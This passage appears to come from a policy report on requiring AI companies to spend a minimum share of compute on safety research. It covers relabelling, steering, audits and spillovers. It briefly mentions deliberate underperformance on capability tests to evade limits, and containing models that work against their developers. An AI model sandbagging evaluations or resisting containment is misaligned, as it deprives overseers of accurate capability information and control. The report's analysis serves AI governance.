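No AI company has yet operated under a safety research floor, so the best evidence on relabelling comes from other rules that depend on a spending share. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that gives a lower tax rate to companies whose research and development (R&D) spending exceeds a certain percentage of sales. After a reform in 2008, the threshold was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones, and companies that qualified paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25%.

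Crossing the threshold can save a company far more than it costs. If a large company earns a profit of 10% of sales and spends 2.5% of sales on R&D, raising R&D to 3% costs it another 0.5% of sales, while the lower tax rate saves it about 1% of sales. Reclassifying existing expenses as R&D earns the same tax cut at almost no cost.

Chen and colleagues used tax records with about 1.2 million annual observations of manufacturing companies from 2008 to 2011. They found that companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies already paid low taxes before 2008 and did not cluster, but they began to cluster at 3% once the reform ended their special rates. The tax cut was clearly changing what companies reported.

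Chen and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by comparing the actual distribution of R&D spending with the smooth distribution they would expect without the programme. Among companies close enough to the threshold to respond, reported R&D in 2011 was 10% higher for small companies, 17% for medium ones and 25% for large ones.

Some of this increase was other spending relabeled as R&D. Chinese accounting rules treat R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries and business travel, so a company can easily move costs between the two. At the threshold, other administrative expenses fell abruptly, by 0.8% of sales for large companies, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no similar drop in other kinds of expenses, and no sign that companies had misreported their sales.

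Chen and colleagues then fitted the data to a model in which companies can either do more R&D or relabel other costs. They estimated that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported R&D. This may somewhat overstate false reporting because, as they acknowledge, some companies may have moved money from administration to research or started to record research they had previously undercounted. Companies relabelled costs even though they had to apply for the tax cut and undergo a special audit.

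If the same fraction applied to a 25% safety floor, about 6 of the 25 points would really be capability research. Under Gan's formula, a company that took the rest of the required compute from capability research would slow down by 15% instead of 22.5%. This reduces the slowdown by more than a χ of 0.2 would, so relabelling on the scale found in China could matter more than an ordinary spillover.

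The Chinese figure is only a rough guide. Safety and capability research use the same chips and much of the same code, so they are at least as easy to confuse as office costs and R&D. But a regulator of frontier AI would have only a few companies to check, and their computers can record every job. The study also offers no evidence on whether companies would steer mandated safety research towards commercially useful work. The Chinese government wanted companies to choose profitable research, so a company that did this was serving the programme's purpose.

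Rules that set a minimum share of spending are closer in form to a safety floor. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain size or profit thresholds to spend 2% of their average profits from the previous three years on social causes. A company can pick causes that improve its image, much as an AI company could pick safety work that improves its products. US health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality, or refund the difference. An insurer below the minimum can comply by letting medical costs rise, whether or not patients get better care. Under both rules, a company can meet the spending requirement without producing the intended result, but the incentives alone do not show how often companies do this.

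### What became of OpenAI's pledge

The closest thing to a safety floor at a leading AI company is OpenAI's 20% pledge, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI described a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, as its main bet on aligning superintelligence, but expected many other teams to contribute. The new team's work was to be in addition to existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer.

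*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published research on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

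Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the problems began. Several said the team's access to compute got worse after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike's public account supports them.

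The pledge was also too vague to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and then most of the compute in the final year. If the percentages refer to the same stock of chips, the first reading requires four times as much computing as the second. Under the last reading, a company could postpone nearly all the work and still say it was keeping its promise.

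US senators asked OpenAI in a 2024 letter whether it would honour the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would, NDTV reported, and Altman wrote on 1 August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Counting work across the company has some basis in the original announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to take part. However, OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current products as separate. If "safety efforts" includes product safety, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

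The episode supports the argument about additional work. When OpenAI's leaders had to divide scarce chips, they gave the team less than it asked for, which suggests that they valued its research less than other uses of the chips. A binding floor could have funded this kind of work. The episode is weaker evidence of steering. After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. Testing is closer to the product, but it is also a reasonable way to find dangers, and they may have preferred it for that reason.

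### Which safety topics companies publish on

Published research gives a broader view of which safety work companies choose without a quota. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and judged how much each topic would help a company make its systems more useful.

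| Topic | Share of papers | Usefulness to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% | High, since it makes models more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Indirect, but possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Some lessons for building better models |
| Reducing power-seeking | 4% | Could make models less useful |
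| Honesty | 4% | High, if the methods work |
| Safer alternatives to current AI designs | 3% | Little in the near term |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% | Little, apart from wider deployment |
| Model organisms | 1% | Little |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0% | Growing as companies deploy agents |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | Little, apart from wider deployment |

The table only loosely fits the idea that companies favour commercially useful safety work. More than half of the papers are on human feedback or robustness, which have clear commercial benefits. Within human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that are ready to use, such as RLHF, over speculative ones such as debate between models. But almost a quarter of the papers are on interpretability, whose commercial benefits are uncertain. Anthropic wrote most of these, possibly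 because of its history and values. Honesty would be very useful, but only 4% of the papers are on it, perhaps because much of the work is still too theoretical to use.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would have little incentive to expand work on model organisms, safety among several AI systems, or safer alternatives to current designs. They added that Anthropic, which pioneered model organisms, might continue anyway. Anthropic did continue, and the discussion below Finke (2026), *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, lists several later posts on the company's alignment blog about models with hidden or faked behaviour. Commercial incentives therefore don't fully predict what a particular company will study.

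*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a harsher conclusion, examined 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used AI models to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. Among these, the companies' papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. A separate keyword search found that only 4% of all the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

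The difference between 4% and 6% is modest, but the companies focused more on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors. It made up over a third of the companies' papers in these areas and about an eighth of the universities'. Counting each institution's share of authorship, companies produced 24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, while universities produced 28 and 53. Customers pay for accuracy, while research on misinformation mostly benefits people who are not customers. None of the papers covered the risk that users become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them, where a finding could count against a product that keeps people engaged.

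Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a concern with extreme future risks that leads researchers to study the model itself rather than how people use it. If the floor were meant to prevent AI from escaping human control, much of the alignment research they criticise would be what the regulator wanted. Whether a company appears to be steering its safety research toward commercially useful work therefore depends partly on which harms the floor is meant to reduce.

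Publications are a poor measure of where compute goes, because a paper that took a week on a few chips counts as much as one that took months on thousands. Delaney and colleagues also note that companies may withhold safety research that improves capabilities, because publishing it would help competitors. The published record could therefore understate the work that steering would favour.

Publication trends are also hard to interpret. Finke had an AI model classify the titles of 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that the count missed many safety posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. They also objected that leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so the total leaves out most capability work. Because the total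 includes product announcements, a company's safety share could fall even as its safety research grew.

All of these studies describe work that companies did voluntarily, so they don't show what a required minimum would add. If companies have already covered the most useful parts of human feedback research, the next project they fund to meet the minimum may be less useful to them than the average published paper.

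### Whether useful safety work still reduces harm

Steering would be less of a problem if the projects that help companies also reduced harm the most. There are good reasons to expect some overlap. A safety method prevents harm only if developers use it, and they are more likely to use one that improves the product. RLHF made chatbots more helpful and less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers. Robustness research could prevent accidents in surgery and driving, and Delaney and colleagues expect it to be key to selling AI for those uses.

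The four-project example was based on the opposite assumption, that the projects with the largest spillovers have the lowest safety values. If the safety values are reversed, human feedback is worth 5, training tools 4, deception tests 2 and containment 1. The company's choice then produces a safety value of 9, while the projects with the lowest spillovers produce only 3. A regulator who required the low-spillover projects would get twice the slowdown but a third of the safety value. The case against steering therefore depends on how safety value and commercial value are related, which nobody has measured across a large set of projects.

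Companies are also more likely to do commercially valuable safety work without a mandate, so requiring it may only make it happen sooner or on a larger scale. A project on containing hostile models may be less likely to succeed but still add more safety, because nobody at the company would do it without the mandate. A fair comparison would therefore count only the harm each project prevents beyond what the company's own plans would have prevented, and the most profitable projects lose much of their advantage on that measure.

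Safety work and commercial interests overlap least where safety makes a product less attractive. Delaney and colleagues note that preventing models from seeking power could limit their ability to pursue goals on their own, which is much of what customers want from an AI agent. Research on addictive products has a similar problem, because a successful safeguard might reduce use. If a floor has broad rules, companies have little reason to choose these topics, however much harm the research might prevent.

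Incentives can also change as models improve. Containing a model that works against its developer has little commercial value while models are mostly obedient or too weak to do much damage. Once a company has a powerful model it cannot trust, it may need containment to use the model at all, so a project with almost no benefit to the company today could become one of its most profitable. A floor could get this research done before companies want it, but only if its rules lead them to choose it while it still looks unprofitable.

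## Rules for what qualifies under a floor

To keep capability gains out of a safety floor, a regulator can count only work that barely affects capabilities, make companies publish what they find, adjust the floor as evidence comes in, or let companies hand the compute to outside researchers. These rules differ in how well they deal with spillovers, steering and relabelling, and all of them depend on reliable records of how companies use their chips. No regulator has yet tried any of them on an AI company.

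### Strict definitions

A floor could borrow the strict definition that Dean and Larsen wrote for a cap, which counts work with any positive effect on capabilities as capability work. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to support any of these. If only research with minimal effects on capabilities qualified, spillovers would be small by design, and a company would have little room to steer toward projects with large capability benefits because none would qualify.

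The difficult cases depend on how a company uses its results. In Dean and Larsen's example accounts, about a tenth of the compute that serves customers also contributes to capabilities, because the company later trains on the conversations. They list data filtering as capability work, but a company might filter out texts about biological weapons purely for safety. The same test of hacking skills is safety research if staff use it to decide whether to release a model, and capability research if they use it to choose a training method. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from work that counts as safety.

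Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capability activities. Restricting those activities should slow AI substantially. The restriction should still do so if companies redescribe their projects to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a project, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. The simplest definition that passes would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one that exempts safety research, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for it, but they would consider dropping the exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

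A regulator can cap capability research without defining safety research, but a floor needs that definition because no work would qualify without it. Classification is therefore a more serious problem for a floor, and so is the mistake Westover and Sheffield are willing to accept, that of counting harmless work as capability research. Under a floor, a safety project misclassified this way earns no credit, so the company has a reason to replace it with one that does.

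How much safety work a strict rule excludes depends on how literally regulators read "any positive effect". Excluding human feedback, honesty and interpretability would rule out about two thirds of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic. Judging each project separately would exclude fewer, because some work on honesty and interpretability hardly changes a model's raw ability. Still, a 25% floor for strictly defined safety work would be ambitious. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of how a company might move compute away from capability research, such safety work grows only from 4% to 11% of the total, and most of the freed compute goes to customers.

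The loss to safety is smaller than these percentages suggest, because companies have commercial reasons to do much of the excluded work anyway. The rule does the most harm to projects that help capabilities a little but not enough for a company to fund them voluntarily. Research on supervising models that can deceive their judges may be an example.

A strict rule can also displace existing safety research. Suppose a company gives 5% of its compute to safety and only a third of that qualifies. It needs another 23 percentage points to reach a 25% floor, instead of 20 under a looser rule. If it takes them all from capability research, Gan's formula gives a slowdown of about 27% without spillovers, compared with 22.5% under the looser rule. But the company could get the extra 3 points by closing its mixed safety projects. Capability research would then slow no more than under the looser rule,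 and the company would lose most of its original safety programme.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, with a threshold for each, instead of defining what counts as safety research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI capabilities, making models safer or helping society withstand AI's effects. This avoids most arguments about what safety research is, because new commercial applications would also be acceptable. The proposal works only if regulators can identify the dangerous research, and it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of safety work.

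### Compulsory publication

The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could separate safety from capability research, partly because companies know far more about their own projects. Its proposed rule, that companies publish the results and code of their safety research, doesn't require regulators to make that distinction. With advance approval, a company could keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask third-party auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and have to make sure that any capability progress was made public.

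This is a strong defence against relabelling. A company that trained its next coding model on safety compute would have to give rivals the code, and outsiders could see that the project had little to do with safety. Exceptions can weaken this defence, though. An exception for code that reveals a model's architecture would often cover the code that competitors most want. A rule that covered code and results but not the trained model would let a company describe an experiment in full and keep the most valuable product, the model, to itself. Long publication deadlines also weaken the defence. If a method makes research 10% faster and the company can wait six months to publish it, the company gets about 18 days of extra progress before anyone else can use the method.

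Publication may do less against spillovers, because the weaker motive to seek capability gains has to outweigh the wider spread of those that remain. Suppose there are four equal companies and each published finding is worth 60% as much to each rival as to the company that made it. The total spillover is then

χ × (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 2.8χ

In the earlier four-project example, a steering company chose work with an average χ of 0.5. Publication reduces the total only if it brings the average below about 0.18. If companies stopped caring about capability gains and chose at random, the average would be about 0.28 and the total would rise from 0.5 to 0.77. If they switched to deception tests and containment, the average would be 0.05 and the total would fall to 0.14.

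These figures probably exaggerate the spread, because companies working on similar problems often make the same discoveries, and a rival gains nothing by reading what it already knows. The leading company may also learn little from the others. But the example shows that weakening the motive isn't enough, because companies also need a reason to prefer projects with small spillovers. Publication provides one only if public scrutiny makes them care about the quality of their safety work. Otherwise, a company that can't gain a lead from its safety compute may use it carelessly.

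Foreign rivals would read the results too. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress already comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. It thinks publishing all AI research is less desirable if the United States acts alone than under an international deal, so its domestic rule covers only safety research. A published capability insight could shorten the lead that gives the US time to slow down.

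The rule could also make safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might keep their production code and algorithms out of published experiments to avoid leaks. Researchers would then study older or simpler models, which may fail in different ways. Very few of the safety papers and posts that GPT-5.6 Sol scored required frontier models, so the loss might be modest. But the sample included only published works, many by people without access to a company's best models. Work that depends on a company's secret training methods is less likely to appear in such a sample, and a publication rule would discourage that work most.

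### Floors that change with the evidence

The AI Futures Project would start with a low floor in case companies misuse it, and Gan's formula gives a sense of the risk. If 70% of compute is reserved for customers, a 5% safety floor leaves 25% for capability research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research too would advance capabilities about 10% faster than if it met the floor honestly and its safety research had no spillover. A 25% floor would leave only 5% for capability research, and the same misuse would advance capabilities about 2.4 times as fast.

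Regulators would adjust the rules and the floor based partly on capability scores such as the ECI, preferably with some private tests. Companies might deliberately make their models underperform to avoid stricter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and having AI systems review the company's research for signs of it. But even with an accurate score, regulators could not tell whether safety research or something else caused an improvement. The group's alternative to publication addresses that question more directly, by having auditors estimate the value of capability insights from safety research.

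The auditors' estimate of χ is not much use to regulators until they decide what the floor is for and know where its compute comes from, because a large spillover can be a reason to raise the floor or to lower it. Suppose regulators want a slowdown of 22.5% and all the compute comes out of capability research. The floor then has to be 25% without a spillover, just over 30% with a χ of 0.2, and 47% with a χ of 0.5. But if the compute comes from serving customers, each additional point speeds up capabilities, so a regulator who wants delay should lower the floor. Gan's model gives another reason to raise it, since a regulator who knows about a spillover can justify requiring more safety research.

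Adjusting the floor for the whole industry also does little to discourage steering. If there are four equal companies, a company that picks projects with large spillovers raises the industry's average spillover by only a quarter as much as its own. A regulator could instead give each project credit in proportion to 1 − χ. In the four-project example, research on human feedback has a χ of 0.6, so 10 points of compute spent on it would earn 4 points toward the floor, while 10 points spent on containment would earn all 10. Companies would then have a direct reason to prefer containment, but auditors would have to estimate χ for every project, and at Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute, one percentage point of credit would be worth almost $100 million a quarter.

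Companies would pressure the auditors who make those estimates. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a similar worry about requiring companies to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so Westover expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements, under strong pressure to let development continue, and to end up approving dangerous work. An auditor guessing at χ would have just as little evidence. A mistake would do less harm, though, because a regulator can correct a floor that is a few points too low but may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model.

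Fixing the adjustment formula in advance would leave less to lobby over, but a fixed formula works badly when something unexpected happens, such as a single safety project turning out to be worth more than all the others. Lifland distinguishes rules that take effect under stated conditions from "quasi-conditional" ones, which regulators adjust as they go in response to broad observations. Either kind of rule gives safety researchers a reason not to write down how their findings might improve capabilities, which would leave auditors with less evidence.

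### Donated compute

The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This makes relabelling much harder, because the company no longer runs the projects. It also separates the choice of research from the company's product plans. An outside group has less reason to avoid unwelcome findings about the donor's models.

A company could still steer research through its choice of recipient. It could favour groups whose research suits its products, or groups that depend on its support and avoid criticising it. A public body could choose the recipients instead, but companies would probably accept that less readily. Donation also does not eliminate spillovers. The donor gains less engineering experience than it would from doing the work itself, but both it and its rivals can still use anything the nonprofits publish.

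Companies free to choose would probably donate little compute, because in-house research can bring capability gains, experience and a better reputation, while a donation brings mainly the reputation. Strict publication rules would make donating more attractive, since a company that donates chips does not have to expose its own code. The two options could therefore work well together, as companies could publish research that reveals few secrets and donate the rest of the required compute.

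For Anthropic, a 5% floor would come to nearly $500 million of compute a quarter, or almost $2 billion a year, and outside groups might struggle to use that much. By comparison, IFP recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year. Nonprofits could have AI agents do much of the research, but they would still need people to direct and check the agents. Many experiments would also require access to the donor's best models, which donated chips alone would not provide.

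### Records and audits

All of these rules require someone to establish how much compute a company has and how the company uses it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can check now or in the near future. For a floor, however, inspectors also need to know the purpose of a training job, which the hardware does not record.

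Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job. For research jobs, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data, and link to any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. Companies would then convert chip hours into a common unit to allow for differences between chips. Without this step, a company could meet a floor with its oldest hardware. For example, if half of its chips were old and the other half were four times as fast, it could meet a 25% floor using only old chips, which would supply just 10% of its computing power.

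AI systems and people would classify the logged jobs. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects from outside the capability category. The projects would be chosen at random, in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the supposed safety compute were really capability research, spread over many projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. But if readers could recognise only one in five of these projects from its description, the chance of detection would drop to about 45%. Publishing a new sample every two weeks would help against careless relabelling, but not against descriptions that no outsider could recognise as capability research. The samples would not reveal steering either, because the descriptions would be true.

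Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that visible compute is allocated as claimed and checking that no other compute is hidden. A company could truthfully report that a quarter of its declared chips go to safety while training a model on undeclared ones. Renting chips makes compute easier to hide, although the auditor could cross-check the company's claims against the cloud provider's records.

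Auditors would need much more than a questionnaire. The AI Futures Project suggests giving them about as much access as privileged employees have, or placing them inside the company. AI systems could do some of the checking and then have their memories wiped to protect trade secrets. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify simple claims about how much compute serves customers, if the penalties were sufficiently harsh. Dean and Larsen also want companies to report through a channel where false statements are punished, starting with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and later using financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt chief executives and boards to check the numbers themselves.

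Even good audits leave a margin of error large enough to matter for a floor. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could do no safety research and still report that it had met a 5% floor. Under a 25% floor, hiding six percentage points of capability research would reduce the slowdown from 22.5% to about 15%, about the same effect as relabelling on the scale found in China.

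### Combining the rules

| Rule | Spillovers | Steering | Relabelling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | Small if auditors foresee how findings will be used | Little room for it | More tempting, since less work qualifies | Shuts out useful mixed research |
| Compulsory publication | Weaker motive, but gains reach rivals | Less rewarding | Costly and visible | Discourages work on the best models |
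| Adjustable floor | Regulators can respond | Little effect unless credit varies by project | Depends on audits | Auditors must guess at χ |
| Donated compute | Gains spread if recipients publish | Moves to the choice of recipient | Very hard | Recipients may lack staff and access |

A strict definition and compulsory publication partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Strictly defined research contains few capability insights, so publishing it gives rivals less, and compulsory publication makes it riskier to present capability research as safety research. The combination is hardest on mixed research that needs a company's best models, because this work earns no credit and need not be published. Credit based on 1 − χ would let some of this research count, but regulators would need experience with project audits before relying on it. A 5% pilot could give auditors that experience, and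 outsiders could check the auditors' estimates against the published results.

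## Whether spillovers are a reason against a floor

A safety floor can aim to produce more safety knowledge, to slow capabilities, or both. Spillovers directly weaken only the slowdown. Someone who mainly wants safety knowledge therefore has little reason to reject a floor because of spillovers, unless the work that speeds up capabilities also teaches researchers little about safety. Someone who mainly wants delay has a stronger objection, particularly if the compute would otherwise have served customers. Spillovers also make a floor cheaper for companies, which could win it more support, but much of that saving comes from the floor slowing them less.

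### Knowledge and delay

The two aims overlap, since delay is useful partly because it gives safety researchers more time. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that this holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because the time they have still matters. But a policy can achieve one aim without the other. A pause with no safety research causes delay but produces little knowledge. A floor can produce knowledge without causing delay if its compute would otherwise have served customers.

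*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a safety requirement fails to slow companies but still reduces risk. Three companies race for a commercial prize, and a rule makes each of them spend 25% of its compute on safety. They respond by raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, the most the rule allows, which leaves none for serving customers. By Gan's equations, AI then reaches the final level about two months sooner than without the rule, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would have fallen to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%, so the extra capability research cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk.

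Rivalry causes the speed-up in this example, but a spillover that sped up research by the same amount would do as much harm. The example probably exaggerates the racing, because companies in this model earn nothing from customers. The example also assumes that researchers learn as much from safety research as before. If a spillover with χ = 0.5 came from work that produced no new safety knowledge, and the compute for it was taken from customers, the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 77%.

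### The case for excluding work with large spillovers

Some safety researchers think that work with large spillovers should not count as safety work. They assume that faster capabilities do serious harm and that there is enough useful work without large spillovers. They often also doubt researchers' judgement about which spillovers are acceptable. In one online debate, a defender of this position agreed that the goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities. He still wanted researchers to aim for minimal capability gains, because competition and motivated reasoning would otherwise lead them to excuse too much. This argument supports a strict definition of the work that counts towards a floor.

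His opponent replied that unreliability and false statements keep companies from using AI in many products, so any real progress on them has commercial value. The two partly disagreed about terms, since the defender meant raw ability and the opponent also counted usefulness to customers. But the reply still casts doubt on how much safety work is both useful and free of spillovers.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should demand strong evidence before accelerating AI. It mainly criticizes deliberate capability work that people defend as helpful to safety, though Conjecture, an AI company, is also concerned about side effects of safety research. In the discussion of the paper, Conjecture added that small gains compound. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment that grows by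 20% a year, the total reaches about $12 billion after ten years.

Commenters objected that compounding does not increase the time saved. If capability grows exponentially at rate k, a discovery that multiplies it by J brings every later milestone forward by

ln(J) / k

At a constant rate of exponential growth, the time a discovery saves doesn't depend on when it is made. If capability doubles every year, a 10% gain saves about 50 days whether it comes now or in five years. One commenter allowed that other kinds of growth might behave differently, and growth that accelerates toward a fixed date does. If capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining until that date, a 10% gain saves about 11 months when ten years remain but only about one month when one year remains. The argument for special caution about early spillovers therefore depends on how AI progress accelerates, which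 the compounding example doesn't establish.

### The A, B and C calculation

The opposing position is that avoiding all work with spillovers gives up useful safety for very little delay. In an online comment on choosing safety projects, a safety researcher defended it by multiplying three numbers:

harm from spillovers / benefit of safety work = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much they advance capabilities, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly, so it resembles χ but applies to people. In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by A × B months. C is the ratio of the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month to the benefit from speeding up safety research by a month.

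The researcher guessed that A was 1% to 10%, B was 10% and C was 10. Spillovers would then cancel 1% to 10% of the value of safety work. His estimate was closer to 1%, because AI progress also comes from growing compute, experience with products and other factors. He thought avoiding 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, because work on the remaining topics would have diminishing returns.

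B was the number he expected others to dispute. He had the impression that many people concerned with safety would put it near 100%, or even at 1,000% for good alignment work. With A at 10% and C at 10, the harm would equal the benefit if B were 100%, and would be ten times as large if B were 1,000%. He also suspected that many complaints about spillovers were really doubts about whether the work improved safety at all.

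Spillovers are a minor consideration when safety research is a small field, but a major one under a 25% floor, because the floor raises A. If a company spends 25% of its compute on safety and 30% on capability research, safety takes 45% of research compute. Spillovers then cancel 45% of the benefit with the original B and C, or 91% with Gan's χ of 0.2 in place of B.

But the product leaves out two effects of a floor. The company does five times as much safety research as before, so a month of work produces more than a month of progress at the old rate. The floor may also take compute from capability research, whereas voluntary extra safety work need not. A fuller calculation compares both speeds with their levels before the floor:

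net benefit = (safety speed − 1) − C × (capability speed − 1)

In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of compute makes safety knowledge grow 1.62 times as fast. Suppose χ is 0.2 and C is 10. If the added compute comes from customers, capabilities advance about 4% faster and the net benefit is 0.62 − 0.38, or about 0.2 months of safety progress for every month the floor applies. If it comes from capability research, capabilities advance 17% more slowly and the net benefit is 0.62 + 1.72, or about 2.3 months.

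A floor that takes its compute from customers stops being worthwhile at a χ of about 0.33. One that takes it from capability research remains worthwhile up to about 1.4, a little beyond the point where it stops slowing capabilities, because it still produces knowledge. For a floor, the high value of C in the original calculation makes the source of the compute the most important question, even though that calculation was an argument for worrying less about spillovers.

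C is also the least certain number. The researcher chose 10 because he thought safety research might be one of about ten equally important ways the world prepares for advanced AI, and faster capabilities leave less time for all of them. In Gan's model, delay helps only by giving safety research more time, and the same figures imply a C slightly below 1. With C at 1, the net benefit is about 0.6 months if customers pay and 0.8 if capability research pays, so spillovers hardly matter. C should also be lower if Christiano is right that holding back progress makes it faster later, but higher if safety research consists of steps that people cannot do in parallel, since more researchers could not then make up for lost time.

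### Differential technological development

A third position is that the balance between safety and capability progress matters more than the speed of either. It applies what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Gan describes moving compute between safety and capability research as a quantitative form of the same idea.

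On this view, a floor should be judged by how much safety knowledge exists when AI reaches a given level of capability. In Gan's scenario without a floor, AI reaches the final level after 18 months' worth of safety research at the original rate. If 25% of compute goes to safety and there is no spillover, that rises to the equivalent of 34 months when the compute is taken from capability research and 29 when it is taken from customers. If it is taken from customers and χ is 1, AI reaches the final level earlier, but still with 26 months' worth of safety research. A floor can therefore increase safety knowledge at a given level of capability even while it speeds up capabilities.

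Taken literally, a ratio is a poor guide for choosing projects. A project that produces one unit of safety progress and no capability progress has an infinite ratio, so it beats a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capability. The opponent in the online debate preferred the second project and proposed subtracting instead:

value = safety progress − X × capability progress

X is the harm done by one unit of capability progress. The second project is better if X is below 9. Under this rule, a floor can include work with substantial spillovers if the safety benefit is large enough, but regulators would have to measure safety and capability progress in comparable units.

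The position is also weaker if some preparation needs calendar time. If safety and capability research both became twice as fast, researchers would know no less about safety at each level of AI capability than they would have otherwise, but legislators would have half as long to pass laws and companies half as long to see how models behave in use. "Whatever the speed" is therefore a reasonable rule only for research that more compute can speed up. IFP's proposal to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or wider use of AI partly avoids this problem, because it also slows the dangerous work.

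### Support and compliance

Spillovers could help a floor win support from people who do not share its aims. Carlsmith notes that an actor who doubts the danger may race whatever others do and may not even want an agreement in which everyone slows down. A floor that also produces more reliable models gives a company with these doubts something it wants. However, a company that accepts a floor for its commercial benefits will probably argue for rules that let it choose the most profitable projects.

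Spillovers also reduce what a company gains by cheating. Suppose a 25% floor takes 20 percentage points of compute from capability research, and a company secretly moves them back. By Gan's formula, its capabilities then advance 29% faster than if it complied when χ is 0, 21% faster when χ is 0.2, 11% faster when χ is 0.5, and no faster when χ is 1. This gain is exactly the slowdown that the floor imposed, so for someone who wants delay, spillovers improve compliance only by weakening the rule. They do benefit someone who wants knowledge, because companies have less reason to abandon the safety work.

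An average spillover can also hide differences between companies. Suppose one company turns safety work into capability gains with a χ of 0.4 and its equally advanced rival cannot do so. The average is 0.2, but the rival would still advance 29% faster by cheating. If both comply, the first company reaches the final level about a month and a half earlier. In Gan's model of the commercial race, that lead raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. The advantage is small, but it gives the rival a reason to oppose the floor as well as to cheat. Publishing the findings would help less than it seems because the rival lacks the skill to use them.

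Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how the benefits of compliance affect an agreement's life. Two countries pause capability research, and either could resume in secret. Let c be a country's payoff if both comply, b its payoff from cheating successfully and r its payoff from an open race. The agreement can hold only if, for both countries,

ln((b − r) / (c − r)) / w ≤ (c − r) / η

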